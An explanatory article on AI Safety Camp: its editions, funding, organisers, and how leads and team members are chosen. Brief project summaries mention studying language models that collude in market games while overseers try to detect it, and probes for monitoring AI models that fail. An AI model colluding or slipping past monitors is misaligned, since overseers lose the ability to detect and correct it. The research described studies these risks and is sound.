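# AI Safety Camp and other part-time remote research programs

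## What a part-time remote research program is

In a part-time remote research program, newcomers to a field do a first research project online, in a small team, alongside a job or a degree. AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a yearly program of this kind. People who have a project in mind apply to lead it, others apply to join, and the teams then work for about three months. The camp began in 2018 as a ten-day residential event and later moved online. Its editions are numbered, and the eleventh, AISC11, ran from January to April 2026.

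AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could do large-scale harm and how people might prevent it. Some of the work is technical, such as building tests that show whether a model behaves dangerously, and some is conceptual. *Research Projects*, which describes the program of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, includes both kinds. At AI Safety Camp, the term also covers law, public communication and campaigns to halt AI development.

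Getting a first experience of AI safety research is hard, mainly because there are few people to learn it from. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Fellowship 2027*, a recruiting page for a ten-week research fellowship, refers to "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working to reduce the risks from the most advanced AI. "Handful" is surely too low, but acceptance rates also suggest a shortage. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels, repeats estimates from a May 2026 guide on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. According to these estimates, selective full-time programs accept roughly 3 to 10% of applications, the AI company Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications for its fellowship, and part-time remote programs accept closer to 20%. Because one person can apply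 to several programs in a season, these rates exaggerate how many people end up without a place.

The full-time programs in Larkin's directory are also concentrated in Berkeley, London and Cambridge, so someone with children in Nairobi or a job in Warsaw can't easily spend a winter at one. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, the organisers' appeal to donors for that edition, presents hosting researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London as a selling point.

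### Three months at AISC11

In November 2025 the organisers of AISC11, AI Safety Camp's 11th edition, posted 27 public projects on the camp's home page and invited people to apply to any of them, or to all of them at once through a generic form. One lead wanted a team to script short YouTube videos about the danger of losing control of AI, with a target of 1,000 subscribers. Another proposed to simulate a market in permits for large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. The simulated AI laboratories would decide how honestly to report their activities, knowing that the regulator's monitoring was unreliable. A third project put language models into market games to see when they collude, whether they need an explicit agreement to do so, and whether a human or an AI overseer can detect it.

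Project leads' requirements for applicants varied as much as their subjects. The permit project called for some comfort with probability, strategic interaction and Python programming. A project on the psychological risks of chatbots was open to entry-level researchers. The YouTube lead preferred people who had taken a course or read a little, but would also take complete beginners, especially those with video experience. One project, on using consumer pressure to change how AI companies behave, excluded "rationalists, transhumanists, etc." This is striking because the camp's organisers advertise on LessWrong, the home of the rationalist community, among other places.

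Applications closed on 23 November, a week later than first planned in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, and project leads had until 21 December to choose their teams. After an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January, the projects ran from 12 January to 19 April. AI Safety Camp expected ten hours a week from everyone. Each team met once a week, and its members did the rest of the work on their own schedules. The organisers tentatively scheduled final presentations for 24 to 27 April, probably at an online conference, as in the past.

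Ten hours a week for fourteen weeks comes to 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. That is very little time for research, particularly as participants spend part of it learning the subject and getting to know the team. The camp used to ask for even less. For the 2024 edition, *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp* set the minimum at five hours a week, including meetings, though project leads could favour applicants with more time.

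The organisers advise people to commit only to the official length of the program, which ends in April, but encourage teams that work well together to continue afterwards.

The program can suit people who are well into another career. Erik Leklem, who worked for the US government on national security and AI governance, joined an AISC11 project on how the public might gain a say in how AI is used. The team planned to study earlier movements around technology, such as the campaign for safer cars, and then run survey experiments on which messages raise public demand for responsible use without looking like a manufactured campaign. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for its next edition, Leklem wrote that the program had played a big part in his ongoing move from government to full-time AI safety work. He was also donating, and his project was still running, so his comment is weak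 evidence of how the typical participant fares.

### Organisers, leads, members and mentors

The organisers are the few staff who select proposals, advise project leaders and run the program. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* describes how two of them divided the work for AISC11. Remmelt Ellen coordinated the stop/pause projects, which aim to halt or slow AI development through advocacy, law or organising, and a colleague took the conceptual and technical research. A third organiser, Linda Linsefors, stepped back to an advisory role. AI Safety Camp later told donors that she had returned to research and that it would like to recruit a replacement.

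Project leads work under the organisers. Each lead proposes a project, picks the team and runs the work week by week. Before AISC11, they were called "research leads". Team members are volunteers who apply to join a lead's team. Teams are small. The organisers budgeted for more than 150 people on 40 projects at AISC11, or about four per team, although the public list later had 27 projects.

A mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises and teaches newcomers. SPAR, another part-time remote program, pairs each newcomer with a mentor. It has let prospective mentors propose any AI safety project if they were senior graduate students, postdoctoral researchers, faculty members or technical staff at AI laboratories. Junior graduate students had to stay close to their own research, and undergraduates could propose a project only in exceptional cases.

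A project lead at AI Safety Camp need not be a mentor in this sense. Some leads are senior, but a person one year into a doctorate can also lead a team, as can someone whose main qualification is having finished an earlier edition of the camp. Such a lead may have only one more project's experience than the rest of the team. Much of the case for and against the camp depends on whether this arrangement works. In the funding case, the organisers describe the camp as "primarily a learning-by-doing training program", in which people try out a role by working on something concrete, and they do not present it as a research institute.

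These programs ask each project to have a theory of change, meaning a chain of steps by which the work is supposed to reduce the risk from AI. AI Safety Camp tells applicants that every project has a plausible one "under some reasonable assumptions", and that the assumptions differ from project to project. Some project leads think that making AI safe is a tractable engineering problem, while others think it is impossible and that nobody should build such systems at all. The organisers let applicants decide which leads to believe.

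### Between a reading course and a fellowship

A newcomer to AI safety can also take a reading course, which requires less commitment than the camp, or apply for a full-time fellowship, which requires much more.

| Program | Hours | Pay | Place | Who chooses the research question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course | 5 a week for 8 weeks | None | Discussion group | Nobody; a syllabus sets the reading |
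| AISC11 | 10 a week for 14 weeks | Usually none | Online | Project lead |
| MATS, a research fellowship | Full-time for 12 weeks | $1,250 a week | Berkeley or London | Fellow and mentor |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Full-time for 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US | Berkeley or London | Fellow and mentor |

*What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* lists three and a half hours of reading and an hour and a half of discussion each week for the reading course. The figures for MATS come from Larkin, and those for Anthropic's fellowship come from Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*.

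A course teaches people what others have found and argued. Some courses now add a short project. For example, *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign-ups open* offered local groups eight weeks of study followed by an optional four-week project. The organisers reported that 63% of earlier participants completed the program, so more than a third did not finish even this lighter commitment.

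A full-time fellowship pays for all of a participant's working time for a season. MATS provides housing in Berkeley or money for it in London, sponsors visas where necessary, and adds $2,000 a week for computing. AI Safety Camp planned to allow each project in its twelfth edition up to $1,000 in total for tools and computing. LASR Labs, in London, is more comparable to the camp because its participants also work in teams. According to *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*, teams of three or four work full-time for thirteen weeks to produce an academic-style paper. At forty hours a week, a team of four would work about 2,080 hours, compared with 560 for a team of four at AISC11 who all kept to their ten hours a week.

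Pay at the camp depends on what the organisers can raise. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* proposed stipends (small fixed payments, not wages) of $1,000 for a team member and $1,500 for a lead, for those who said the money would help their work. Over 140 hours, a team member's stipend would come to about $7 an hour. When the organisers invited people to lead projects for that edition, they had no money for stipends and said that any they raised would go only to participants living in low-income countries.

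The freedom to choose a research question does not follow the same pattern as hours and pay. Some full-time fellows have complete freedom, as in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, a three-month placement in London where people who study how to govern AI each carry out a project they choose. A team member at the camp picks from questions posed by others, and then has as much say as the lead allows. The lead of the consumer-pressure project gave members a lot of say by promising to settle the plan with them.

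MATS, LASR Labs and the Cambridge fellowship all start their winter 2027 cohorts in January and closed applications in September 2026. AI Safety Camp takes its team members in November, so people who missed those deadlines or were rejected can still spend the same months on a camp project from home.

### Where the money comes from

Participants in AI Safety Camp do not pay to take part, so the organisers depend on donors, and a few names recur.

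The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes it as "a giant effective altruist funder". Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was offering new AI safety organisations up to $20 million each in seed funding to build at scale, and more in exceptional cases where the team had a strong track record.

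The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. It has matched other donations to the camp dollar for dollar, up to a limit. AI Safety Camp earmarked matched money for stipends for people on low incomes, teams' expenses and a $10,000 rise in the organisers' pay. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller effective altruist grantmaker, pools donations and gives them, often in modest sums, to individuals and young projects working on risks to humanity's future.

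Manifund is a website where people post projects and ask the public for money. Each project has a funding minimum and a goal. The project receives the money donors pledge only if the total reaches the minimum and Manifund approves the project; otherwise the donors get it back. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen set a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000, with a closing date of 6 March 2026. The minimum was a thousandth of the $20 million in seed funding that a new organisation could seek from Coefficient Giving that autumn.

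### The twelfth edition

That appeal was for AISC12. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match donations until 31 March 2026, with up to $90,000 of matching money left. AI Safety Camp told donors that the first $126,000 would cover the edition's basic costs, and that with $180,000 it would try to hire another organiser. It also said it wanted to put more emphasis on rigorously examining the assumptions behind research proposals during the application process, and on incubating projects in areas it sees as neglected, particularly projects to slow down AI development.

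The twelfth AI Safety Camp appeared to be going ahead as of 4 November 2026, when an update by Larkin listed team applications as opening on 13 November and closing on the 29th. These dates are second-hand, from a directory that tracks dozens of deadlines, and the organisers changed the equivalent dates for AISC11 after publishing them. If the dates hold and the organisers leave seven weeks between the deadline and the opening weekend, as they did for AISC11, teams will start work in mid-January 2027.

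## How AI Safety Camp moved from residential camps to online teams

The founders of AI Safety Camp expected people to finish their research in person. *Proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp* (Remmelt, 2018), which Remmelt Ellen posted in February 2018, described several months of online work in groups of three to five, at five to ten hours a week, followed by a two-week retreat. The founders thought that people could explore a question part-time and remotely, but that finishing a project takes intensive communication, which is easier in person. Limiting the full-time part to two weeks also made it manageable for people who were working or studying.

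The founders planned to use experts sparingly, because few people in the field had time to train newcomers. An adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours commenting on proposals before the work began, and about as much time commenting on draft papers at the end, much as a peer reviewer does. After asking around, they believed they could find advisers for those two stages but would struggle to get longer commitments.

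Participants would propose their own research questions. A suitable question was closely related to recent papers, allowed quick progress, and could be divided among several people. One example was comparing solutions to a problem in DeepMind's "gridworlds", simple simulated environments for testing whether an AI system behaves safely. The founders admitted that these conditions favoured incremental work over new approaches. They accepted this because the camp was partly meant to produce researchers, who could attempt riskier work later. They still expected three out of five teams to leave the retreat with initial results and a first draft that advisers found promising.

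### Gran Canaria

Linda Linsefors came up with the idea for the camp. She had a doctorate in theoretical physics, had studied AI safety online for about a year, and wanted people to work with. She looked for them at an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017, and a handful of volunteers were soon meeting over video calls to plan a camp. They intended to hold it in Berlin or the UK in July 2018, after testing the format in April with a small pilot in Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria, which was cheap and where local contacts could arrange a venue.

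The organisers had reserved a flat that slept twelve for the pilot. According to a report Linsefors co-wrote the month after the camp, 32 people applied, mostly with strong applications, so the organisers booked an entire hostel and held the full camp three months early. It ran from 12 to 22 April 2018. AI Safety Camp's own statistics list 31 applicants, 27 people accepted and 20 attending, in five teams. The report lists 25 accepted.

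Moving the camp to an earlier date eliminated most of the time meant for online work. Teams had about six weeks to prepare instead of several months, and the stay shrank from two weeks to ten days. The organisers also rushed out documents and spent too little time comparing venues.

On the island, teams worked for two days and presented their ideas on the fourth day. The next two days mixed research with sessions meant to help stuck teams, such as "research ducking", in which people worked through their research problems in pairs. After a day off, the teams had three more days before their final presentations. Some participants found the support sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up daylight hours that teams wanted for research. The organisers recommended making them optional and moving them to the evening. Two people were responsible for helping with personal difficulties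 and conflicts within teams, but they had little to do because everyone got along.

Forming the teams was harder. While the topics were still open, the organisers accepted people on the condition that they find a team, which left applicants unsure whether they had a place. One team of five split in two because one of its topics was too small for that many people, and the organisers suggested a limit of four people per team for future camps.

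The plan for using experts also ran into trouble because many senior researchers replied slowly to requests for advice. If the organisers waited until teams had chosen their topics, the answers might arrive too late to help, but writing earlier would mean bothering many people who turned out to specialise in something else. The organisers had no time to work out a strategy, so the teams contacted advisers themselves. Some got comments on their proposals from established researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Owain Evans. But even a few hours of expert time per team was hard to arrange, and the camp later tried two quite different ways around this.

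### Prague and Madrid

Most of the original organisers were exhausted after Gran Canaria and did not want to lead another camp soon. Some of the participants took over and, together with the Czech effective altruism association, held the second camp at Louti, near Prague, from 4 to 14 October 2018. They had more time to plan, so they could give people longer to prepare. The call for applicants announced seven weeks of preparation in online study groups, then ten days on site. Teams would aim for a research paper, but an extensive blog post or a code repository was also acceptable. Applications rose to 57, and 27 people attended, in ten teams.

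The organisers of the first camp had expected a later edition around March 2019 in Blackpool, at a hotel that offered researchers free accommodation. The third edition instead ran in Madrid from 26 April to 5 May 2019, with 28 participants in nine teams. It had eight organisers, more than any other edition, but seven of the 40 people accepted as participants were also organisers, so some of them probably had their own research to do while running the camp.

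The first three camps depended on volunteers who could do a lot of work for one season and then hand over to someone else. This kept the camp going, but each new group had to find a venue and learn the job from scratch. Ellen advised the Prague organisers and was burned out by the time he returned as an organiser in Madrid.

### COVID and the end of the ten-day camp

The fourth edition was planned for Toronto, but because of COVID the organisers quickly moved it onto video calls, where 24 people in six teams worked from 1 to 10 May 2020. Participants still did their main work in a single ten-day block, although the reason for the block had been that they shared a house.

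In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen named AISC3 and AISC4 as the lowest-quality editions in his opinion. He attributed this to his own burnout and the set-up "across rooms in a Spanish hotel" for the first, the sudden switch to video for the second, and a shoestring budget for both. A note in the camp's statistics document supports his view of AISC3, held in Madrid. It describes the camp as "probably our least well-organised edition" and records an experienced researcher's rough conclusion that it was "on the edge of fundable". The budget explanation is less convincing for AISC4, since the organisers had raised about $40,000 for Toronto and spent only about $11,000 of it. Lack of time to redesign the camp seems a better explanation, although the organisers may have counted their own unpaid work as part of the shoestring budget.

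Even a weak edition could be worth attending. Chris Leong, who took part in AISC4 and later returned as a project lead, told donors in a comment that the chance to debate AI safety with such knowledgeable peers had been of "immense value" to him. Of four more advanced participants, the organisers noted that two were very happy with their teams and two guessed that the camp had been a better use of their time than the alternatives. The organisers could not tell what the rest thought.

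AISC5 was the first edition with a schedule designed for people at home. It ran for about eighteen weeks, from 23 January to 30 May 2021. The longer schedule was probably a bigger change than the switch to video. The founders had wanted people in one place, and had planned a short retreat because few people can leave a job or a degree for long. Once nobody had to travel, the organisers could spread the work over several months. Money left over from Toronto paid for the whole edition. It remained small, with 22 participants in twelve teams, so a typical team had two people.

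### A year of established mentors

For AISC6, which ran from 15 January to 5 June 2022, the organisers let mentors who already knew the field pick the research topics. The founders had instead asked experts to comment on participants' ideas.

Applications rose from 39 to 229. The mentors' names probably attracted some of the applicants, but the camp was also better funded than the year before, and growing interest in AI safety would have raised the number anyway. The organisers accepted 49 people, and 45 took part in 13 teams.

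This arrangement did not last, and it seems to have been unusual for the camp. Commenting on a later AI Safety Camp funding appeal, an AISC6 participant who had since become a full-time researcher recalled that established mentors had proposed that year's projects. He thought it was the only edition with many such mentors. He had found the camp "fantastic", but argued that the mentors could not fully explain why it worked, since other editions had also worked well without them.

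In October 2022 the organisers returned to Louti for AISC7. They invited twelve researchers instead of opening applications, and eleven attended while one worked remotely. The camp cost about $2,000 per participant, compared with $67 per participant in running costs for AISC6. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor to AI safety work, collapsed the following month, and the organisers did not pay the stipends they had promised.

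Every edition since then has been online. The camp left its hotels and hostels because of COVID, but by late 2022 the organisers could travel to Prague again, and did. Later editions more likely stayed online because of the cost of housing people and the number who could take part from home. AISC10 had 156 team members, and a residential camp of that size would have needed several venues like the hostel in Las Palmas.

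### Applicants take over the projects

For AISC8, in 2023, the organisers introduced the present system of applicant-led projects. They admitted 14 of the 22 people who applied to lead. AI Safety Camp's call for team members offered "an experienced research lead" and a choice of projects, some open to people with no background in mathematics or machine learning.

The online camp kept part of the residential camp's timetable. In *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8*, Remmelt (2023) described how teams discussed and settled on a proposal, prepared online, and then did the research in "intensive coworking sprints". They presented their findings at a final weekend, also online. Remmelt counted fourteen teams, while the camp's statistics list sixteen.

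By AISC9, in 2024, the organisers were also letting project leads choose their team members. In its call for leads, AI Safety Camp wrote, "Your project is totally in your hands." Linsefors and Ellen would help people turn an idea into a plan, then mostly leave them to carry it out. When AI Safety Camp raised money for the following edition, it said that the organisers helped leads think through and scope their projects, and that the leads guided their teammates.

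This format was also a response to the shortage of experts. One of the organisers, replying to critics of AISC9, said that MATS takes its mentors from a small pool of well-known researchers and so has to make the most of their time. AI Safety Camp invited anyone with a suitable project and some research experience to apply, so it could find unknown leads who would gladly give more hours in return for help with their work. The founders had tried to make do with a few hours of expert advice for each team, but under the new format a project could go ahead without any.

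The camp lost at least one funder's support in the process. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended against a grant for what he believed was the 2023 edition. He thought the leads were markedly weaker than in earlier years, and the new format made their quality matter more. The AISC6 participant, however, glanced through the projects for AISC9 and was surprised to find them no worse on average than those his own mentors had proposed. Habryka's assessment deserves more weight as a judgement of the plans, since he went through the leads and their teams to decide on a grant, but he made it before the teams had done any work.

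### The editions compared

The figures below for the first ten editions come mainly from AI Safety Camp's own statistics. From AISC8 onwards, participant numbers include team members but not leads. Until AISC5, the organisers asked people to rate "topic generation", which suggests that participants were still coming up with the questions themselves.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Who set the research questions | Participants | Projects | Organisers |
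|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 12–22 April 2018 | Las Palmas, Gran Canaria | Participants | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| AISC2 | 4–14 October 2018 | Louti, near Prague | Probably participants | 27 | 10 | 6 |
| AISC3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | Probably participants | 28 | 9 | 8 |
| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online, planned for Toronto | Probably participants | 24 | 6 | 7 |
| AISC5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | Online | Probably participants | 22 | 12 | 5 |
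| AISC6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | Online | Mentors | 45 | 13 | 4 |
| AISC7 | 9–18 October 2022 | Louti, near Prague | Unclear | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| AISC8 | 4 March–18 June 2023 | Online | Research leads | 65 | 16 | 3 |
| AISC9 | 13 January–25 April 2024 | Online | Research leads | 122 | 29 | 2 |
| AISC10 | 11 January–20 April 2025 | Online | Research leads | 156 | 31 | 3 |
| AISC11 | 12 January–19 April 2026 | Online | Project leads | Unclear | 27 listed | 2 |

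The start date of AISC8 is 4 January in the statistics but 4 March in the call for applicants. The call also lists a length of three and a half months, which fits only the March date.

The number of participants in AISC9 is harder to establish because the organisers published two other totals. Early in the edition, AI Safety Camp told donors that 130 participants had joined 26 projects, but when the edition ended, it announced 159 participants. The difference is 29, which is also the number of teams in the statistics, so the lower total probably excludes the leads and the higher one includes one lead per team. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic and doesn't fit exactly, because the statistics have 122 team members, or 126 with four people who applied late and still joined a project, rather than 130. The number of projects is easier to reconcile. The organisers had opened applications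 for 29, and according to the statistics, five were cancelled and two split, which would leave 26.

On any of these counts, the camp grew quickly once applicants could lead projects. Of the roughly 134 teams in the first ten editions, 60 belonged to AISC9 and AISC10. Meanwhile, the number of organisers fell from six for 20 participants in Gran Canaria to two for about 159 at AISC9. The camp needed fewer organisers partly because nobody had to book a hostel or buy food once it moved online, and partly because the leads took over much of the work of recruiting and running teams.

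### Who runs the camp

Ellen is the only person connected with every edition, though in Prague he only advised. The other organisers have changed almost completely several times. Kristi Uustalu helped run AISC6, AISC7 and AISC8. Linsefors, who started the camp, does not appear among the organisers again until AISC8. She and Ellen then ran AISC9 by themselves, and Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, joined them for AISC10.

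By then the camp had a fixed yearly cycle. The organisers planned in August, took applications from leads in September and helped those applicants improve their proposals in October. Team applications opened in November.

This calendar put much of the organisers' work into the autumn, when they gave individual feedback on every proposal, including those they would turn down. An online camp can add teams without housing more people, but in its announcement at the end of AISC9, AI Safety Camp called this feedback "the biggest bottleneck in our system" and asked for volunteers to help. The number of people applying to lead a project rose from 22 for AISC8 to 40 for AISC9 and 51 for AISC10.

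Linsefors stepped back after AISC10. In his appeal for AISC11, Ellen proposed hiring a third organiser to take over her tasks, in particular helping Kralisch evaluate technical proposals. He would commit to 25 projects if only he and Kralisch ran the camp, and to 35 with a third organiser. AISC11 had 27 public projects, close to the number he had promised for two organisers.

Linsefors's departure also worried at least one donor. Austin Chen, who gave $1,000, commented on the appeal that he had heard good things about her and was unsure how much to read into her absence. He suspected a vicious cycle in which organisers leave because there is no money and funders hold back because there are no organisers. Ellen replied that stable funding would let organisers commit fully and plan ahead, instead of "organising on the fly", but he did not address Linsefors's departure.

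## How projects are selected and teams are formed

AI Safety Camp now chooses projects before it chooses participants. In the first five editions, the organisers accepted participants, had them brainstorm ideas together, and then sorted them into teams by which ideas they liked. Linsefors, in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, calls this "kind of a mess". It was hard to coordinate, and the members of some teams only superficially wanted the same thing. Today a prospective lead writes a plan, the organisers check it, and applicants can read it before they decide whether to join. Linsefors thinks the camp lost something when participants stopped inventing the projects together, but she considers the loss worth it, partly because leads now sort through applicants, which used to be a huge task for the organisers.

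### The call for leads

The organisers look for project leads in late summer. For AISC11, Kralisch posted the call on 6 September 2025, with applications due by 28 September. Applicants qualified to lead a research project if they had done a year of a doctorate, an earlier AI safety program or a research internship at an AI safety organisation.

For stop/pause projects, AI Safety Camp instead required the lead to have already overseen work in the same area, or to send a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had. For example, someone who wanted to help tech workers build collective bargaining power needed experience organising them. The AISC10 call had no separate rule of this kind. The addition is sensible, because a year of doctoral research is little evidence of whether someone can organise a workforce.

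Leads do not need an original idea, but they have to understand the one they propose and credit its source. They could submit as many proposals as they wanted for AISC10, but at most two for AISC11, and they could lead only one of those. The organisers comment on every proposal, so the cap probably saves them a lot of work.

### The written plan

Leads write their plans on a template from AI Safety Camp. They write for potential team members, because the camp posts the final version of each accepted plan on its website. They start with a summary of 50 to 200 words, then explain in more detail the theory of change, the assumptions about AI and society it depends on, the steps of the work, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

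The organisers also suggest that leads describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project. This may be the most useful question on the form, because each team member has about 140 hours, some of them spent getting started, and many teams will only manage something close to the least ambitious version.

Each lead names an output for the end of the camp, such as a paper, a blog post or a web tool. A section on downsides covers ways the project could make the world worse, which doesn't include the team achieving nothing. The lead also sets a team size, normally three to five people including the lead, and lists the skills that every member needs and any that the lead lacks.

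### Feedback, then a decision

Prospective project leads can apply with an unfinished plan. Everyone who applied to lead at AISC11 by the deadline was guaranteed at least one call with an organiser and had until 19 October to revise their plan. The organiser whose ideas were closest to the applicant's gave most of the help, and the organisers also asked former leads and a few other trusted people for comments. The organisers then judged only the revised plan, which helps people with a good idea who have never written a proposal.

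AI Safety Camp listed four criteria for AISC10, and they were almost the same as the year before:

- **Theory of change.** If the project succeeds, the lead can explain how this makes the world safer.
- **Plan.** The lead has thought the steps through, and a remote team can carry them out in three months.
- **Downside risk.** The lead knows what harm the project could do and has a plan to limit it.
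- **The lead.** The organisers believe that this person has the skills, time and commitment to see the project through.

A proposal's theory of change only has to hold under plausible assumptions, even if the organisers don't share them. Ellen told donors that the organisers might accept proposals they did not yet consider a priority, if the leads used the feedback and put time into guiding their teams.

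The organisers are strictest about harm, according to a comment by Linsefors on the same appeal. The most common danger is that a project speeds up progress in what AI systems can do (their capabilities) and so brings dangerous systems closer. Ellen told donors flatly that the organisers decline projects that enable capability work. The call for leads had a softer rule, that they would reject a project if they thought it would enhance capabilities more than safety. The softer rule is easier to apply, because much safety research, such as work on how language models reason, could also help someone build a better model. Some leads address the problem in their plans. Joel Christoph, who proposed the simulated market in training permits at AISC11, promised a "strict no capabilities policy".

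The fourth criterion depends less on credentials than one might expect. In a comment on Ellen's appeal, Tristan Williams, who led a project at the previous camp, wrote that he probably lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR and that AI Safety Camp had judged him largely on his idea.

### A minimum standard instead of a competition

Linsefors told donors that the organisers accept every project that meets a minimum standard. This lets them judge each proposal by itself and help every applicant improve, since a better plan from one lead does not take a place from another. If they had only ten places for 31 proposals, they would have to rank projects as different as a YouTube channel and a piece of mathematics, and reject some they thought perfectly good.

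The acceptance rates fit her description. The organisers accepted 64% of the people who applied to lead at AISC8. For AISC10, 51 people applied, and the organisers listed 32 projects, 30 of which had a lead, which gives a rate of about 59%. The rate fell only slightly while applications more than doubled, whereas with a fixed number of places it would have fallen by more than half.

The latest figures cover only research projects. On a donation page for "the upcoming edition", AI Safety Camp reported that Kralisch had evaluated 31 proposals and accepted 19, or 61%, while the number of stop/pause projects had doubled to ten. This was almost certainly AISC11, because the organisers had already run ten editions and Linsefors had gone back to research. The public list for AISC11 roughly matches these figures, with ten projects on stopping AI or on how society makes decisions about it, followed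 by 17 others. The two accepted research projects missing from the list may have fallen through before applications opened. The share of people Kralisch turned down may also be lower than 39%, since an applicant with two proposals could lead only one.

If he did all this between the two deadlines, he handled about ten proposals a week, including a call with each applicant. He also judged plans he had helped improve, which could make an organiser lenient, though he still rejected 12.

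A minimum standard lets in projects that only just pass. Linsefors was not surprised that some people disliked most of the projects on the list, but she expected them to disagree about which ones were bad. Donors and former participants disagree about whether the standard is too low.

The system also depends on having room for every proposal that passes. AISC11 was already about full, with 27 public projects when Ellen had promised 25 for two organisers. If many more proposals had passed, the organisers would have had to rank them after all or give each one less attention.

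### What applicants read

One AISC11 project, listed under Jeanice Koorndijk, was about evaluations, the tests AI companies use to find out whether a model is dangerous. According to the published plan, companies base important safety decisions on these tests although the methods are immature. Social scientists and others have long studied deception, bias and the pursuit of power, but they can't run evaluations unless they work with AI engineers or become engineers themselves.

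The team would study research methods from other fields, use them to set standards for evaluations, and check current practice against those standards. It would also develop an existing prototype into tools for non-engineers. The theory of change was that more kinds of experts would then take part, evaluations would improve, companies would make better safety decisions, and the risk from AI would fall. This assumes that technical difficulty is the main thing keeping these experts away and that companies would act on better tests. Neither assumption is certain, but both are reasonable enough to pass the camp's test.

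All members needed a basic understanding of AI safety and its evaluations, along with good research and communication skills. The plan then described eight places:

| Role | People | What applicants should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Research manager | 1 | Project management, and some knowledge of evaluations or willingness to learn before the start |
| Research and review of current practice | 3 | Training in empirical methods, experience with literature reviews |
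| Tool building | 3 | Software engineering or interface design |
| Adoption and community | 1 | Experience of building communities, ideally in a technical field |

Eight people is about twice the usual team. At ten hours a week they would have 1,120 hours between them, but somebody would have to coordinate three strands of work among people who had never met. The plan gave this job to the research manager, though AI Safety Camp warns leads in its template that if they delegate a task such as scheduling and the other person fails, they have to step in. The plan's measures of success included adoption by major AI companies and widespread use of the tools, which no team could expect to achieve by April. A written framework and a working tool were more realistic.

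Other leads on AI Safety Camp's list had very different requirements, so a newcomer's chances depend heavily on which project they pick. Adrians Skapars proposed to study when probes fail. Probes are simple classifiers that monitor an AI model for worrying behaviour. He told applicants that the work was "very easy" and needed almost no background beyond knowing how the models work. He wanted people who could program in Python, but added that ChatGPT could probably handle the harder code. Jobst Heitzig wanted to design AI agents that gently increase the power of humans in general instead of maximising a goal. His team members had to understand Markov decision processes, a mathematical model of making choices step by step, well, and most of them needed experience with deep learning.

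### How leads choose their teams

AISC10 received 405 applications for 32 projects, or about 13 per project. Ellen reported that applications had risen by 65% and projects by 19%, which implies about 245 applications for 27 projects the year before, or about nine per project. Linsefors gives a total of 420 applicants for AISC10, of whom the leads selected 192. The extra 15 may have applied late, since the organisers told applicants there was no hard cut-off.

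By her count, 46% of applicants got a place, more than twice the rate of about 20% that Larkin repeats for part-time remote programs in general. The leads chose an average of six people per project, also more than the template's normal team size. The camp's statistics list only 156 team members for AISC10, so some of the 192 probably never started or left early.

The average of thirteen per project counts each applicant once, but applicants can apply to as many projects as they like, so a lead may have read many more than thirteen applications. Applicants can join only one project. In a reply to a question about the AISC10 list, AI Safety Camp explained that people who had joined two teams in the past usually ran out of time and dropped out of one.

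The lead screens the applications, holds the interviews and makes the final choice. For AISC11, leads had four weeks to do this, ending just before Christmas. The organisers do not overrule them, and Linsefors wrote that she would never ask a lead to accept someone they did not want. She reported that many leads were impressed by their applicants, some of whom were more senior than the lead.

The organisers give personal feedback to everyone who applies to lead a project, but they can't do this for the hundreds of unsuccessful team applicants. For AISC10, they sent these applicants a standard email and offered to introduce them to other applicants living nearby.

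### Where selection can go wrong

Some leads leave the scope of their project open and let the team decide what to do. Linsefors had warned these leads how this could go wrong. She would still like to see more such projects, but considers them harder to run and would set higher requirements for their leads. In Chris Leong's AISC10 project on training AI systems to give wise advice, members could pursue anything within the topic. Leong warned applicants that they would need to be independent. He later told donors that members had contributed ideas he would never have considered and produced "some great outputs". Leong was judging his own team, but his account suggests that an open scope can work with the right people.

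Some projects receive many applications, while others struggle to fill a team. The organisers' main remedy is the generic application to all projects, which gives leads of less popular projects more people to consider but gives other leads more to read. Leads can also adapt to demand, as Roland Pihlakas did for AISC10 by offering three possible projects and promising to run whichever attracted the most interest.

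Two AISC10 projects had no lead when team applications opened. One was a policy paper on how to pause the training of very large AI models, and the other was a campaign to show short videos about stopping AI to a million people a week. The organisers advertised both with a note that they could go ahead only if someone came forward to lead them. Some listed projects also fall through, as five of the 29 did at AISC9.

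Many leads have never hired anyone. AI Safety Camp promised them "structure and guidance" for recruitment in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Writing the plan also helps, because leads have to decide which skills they need before they meet any applicants. But this is modest preparation for choosing several strangers from written applications and an interview. By the time a lead realises they chose badly, the other good applicants may have joined different teams.

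### Plans for stricter questioning

AI Safety Camp plans to examine project leads' assumptions more rigorously for AISC12. Leads already write these assumptions down, so the change would be in how closely the organisers question them. The organisers could use the answers to reject more proposals or to give better feedback. Their stated aim is to help participants develop stronger research intuitions, which suggests they intend to give better feedback.

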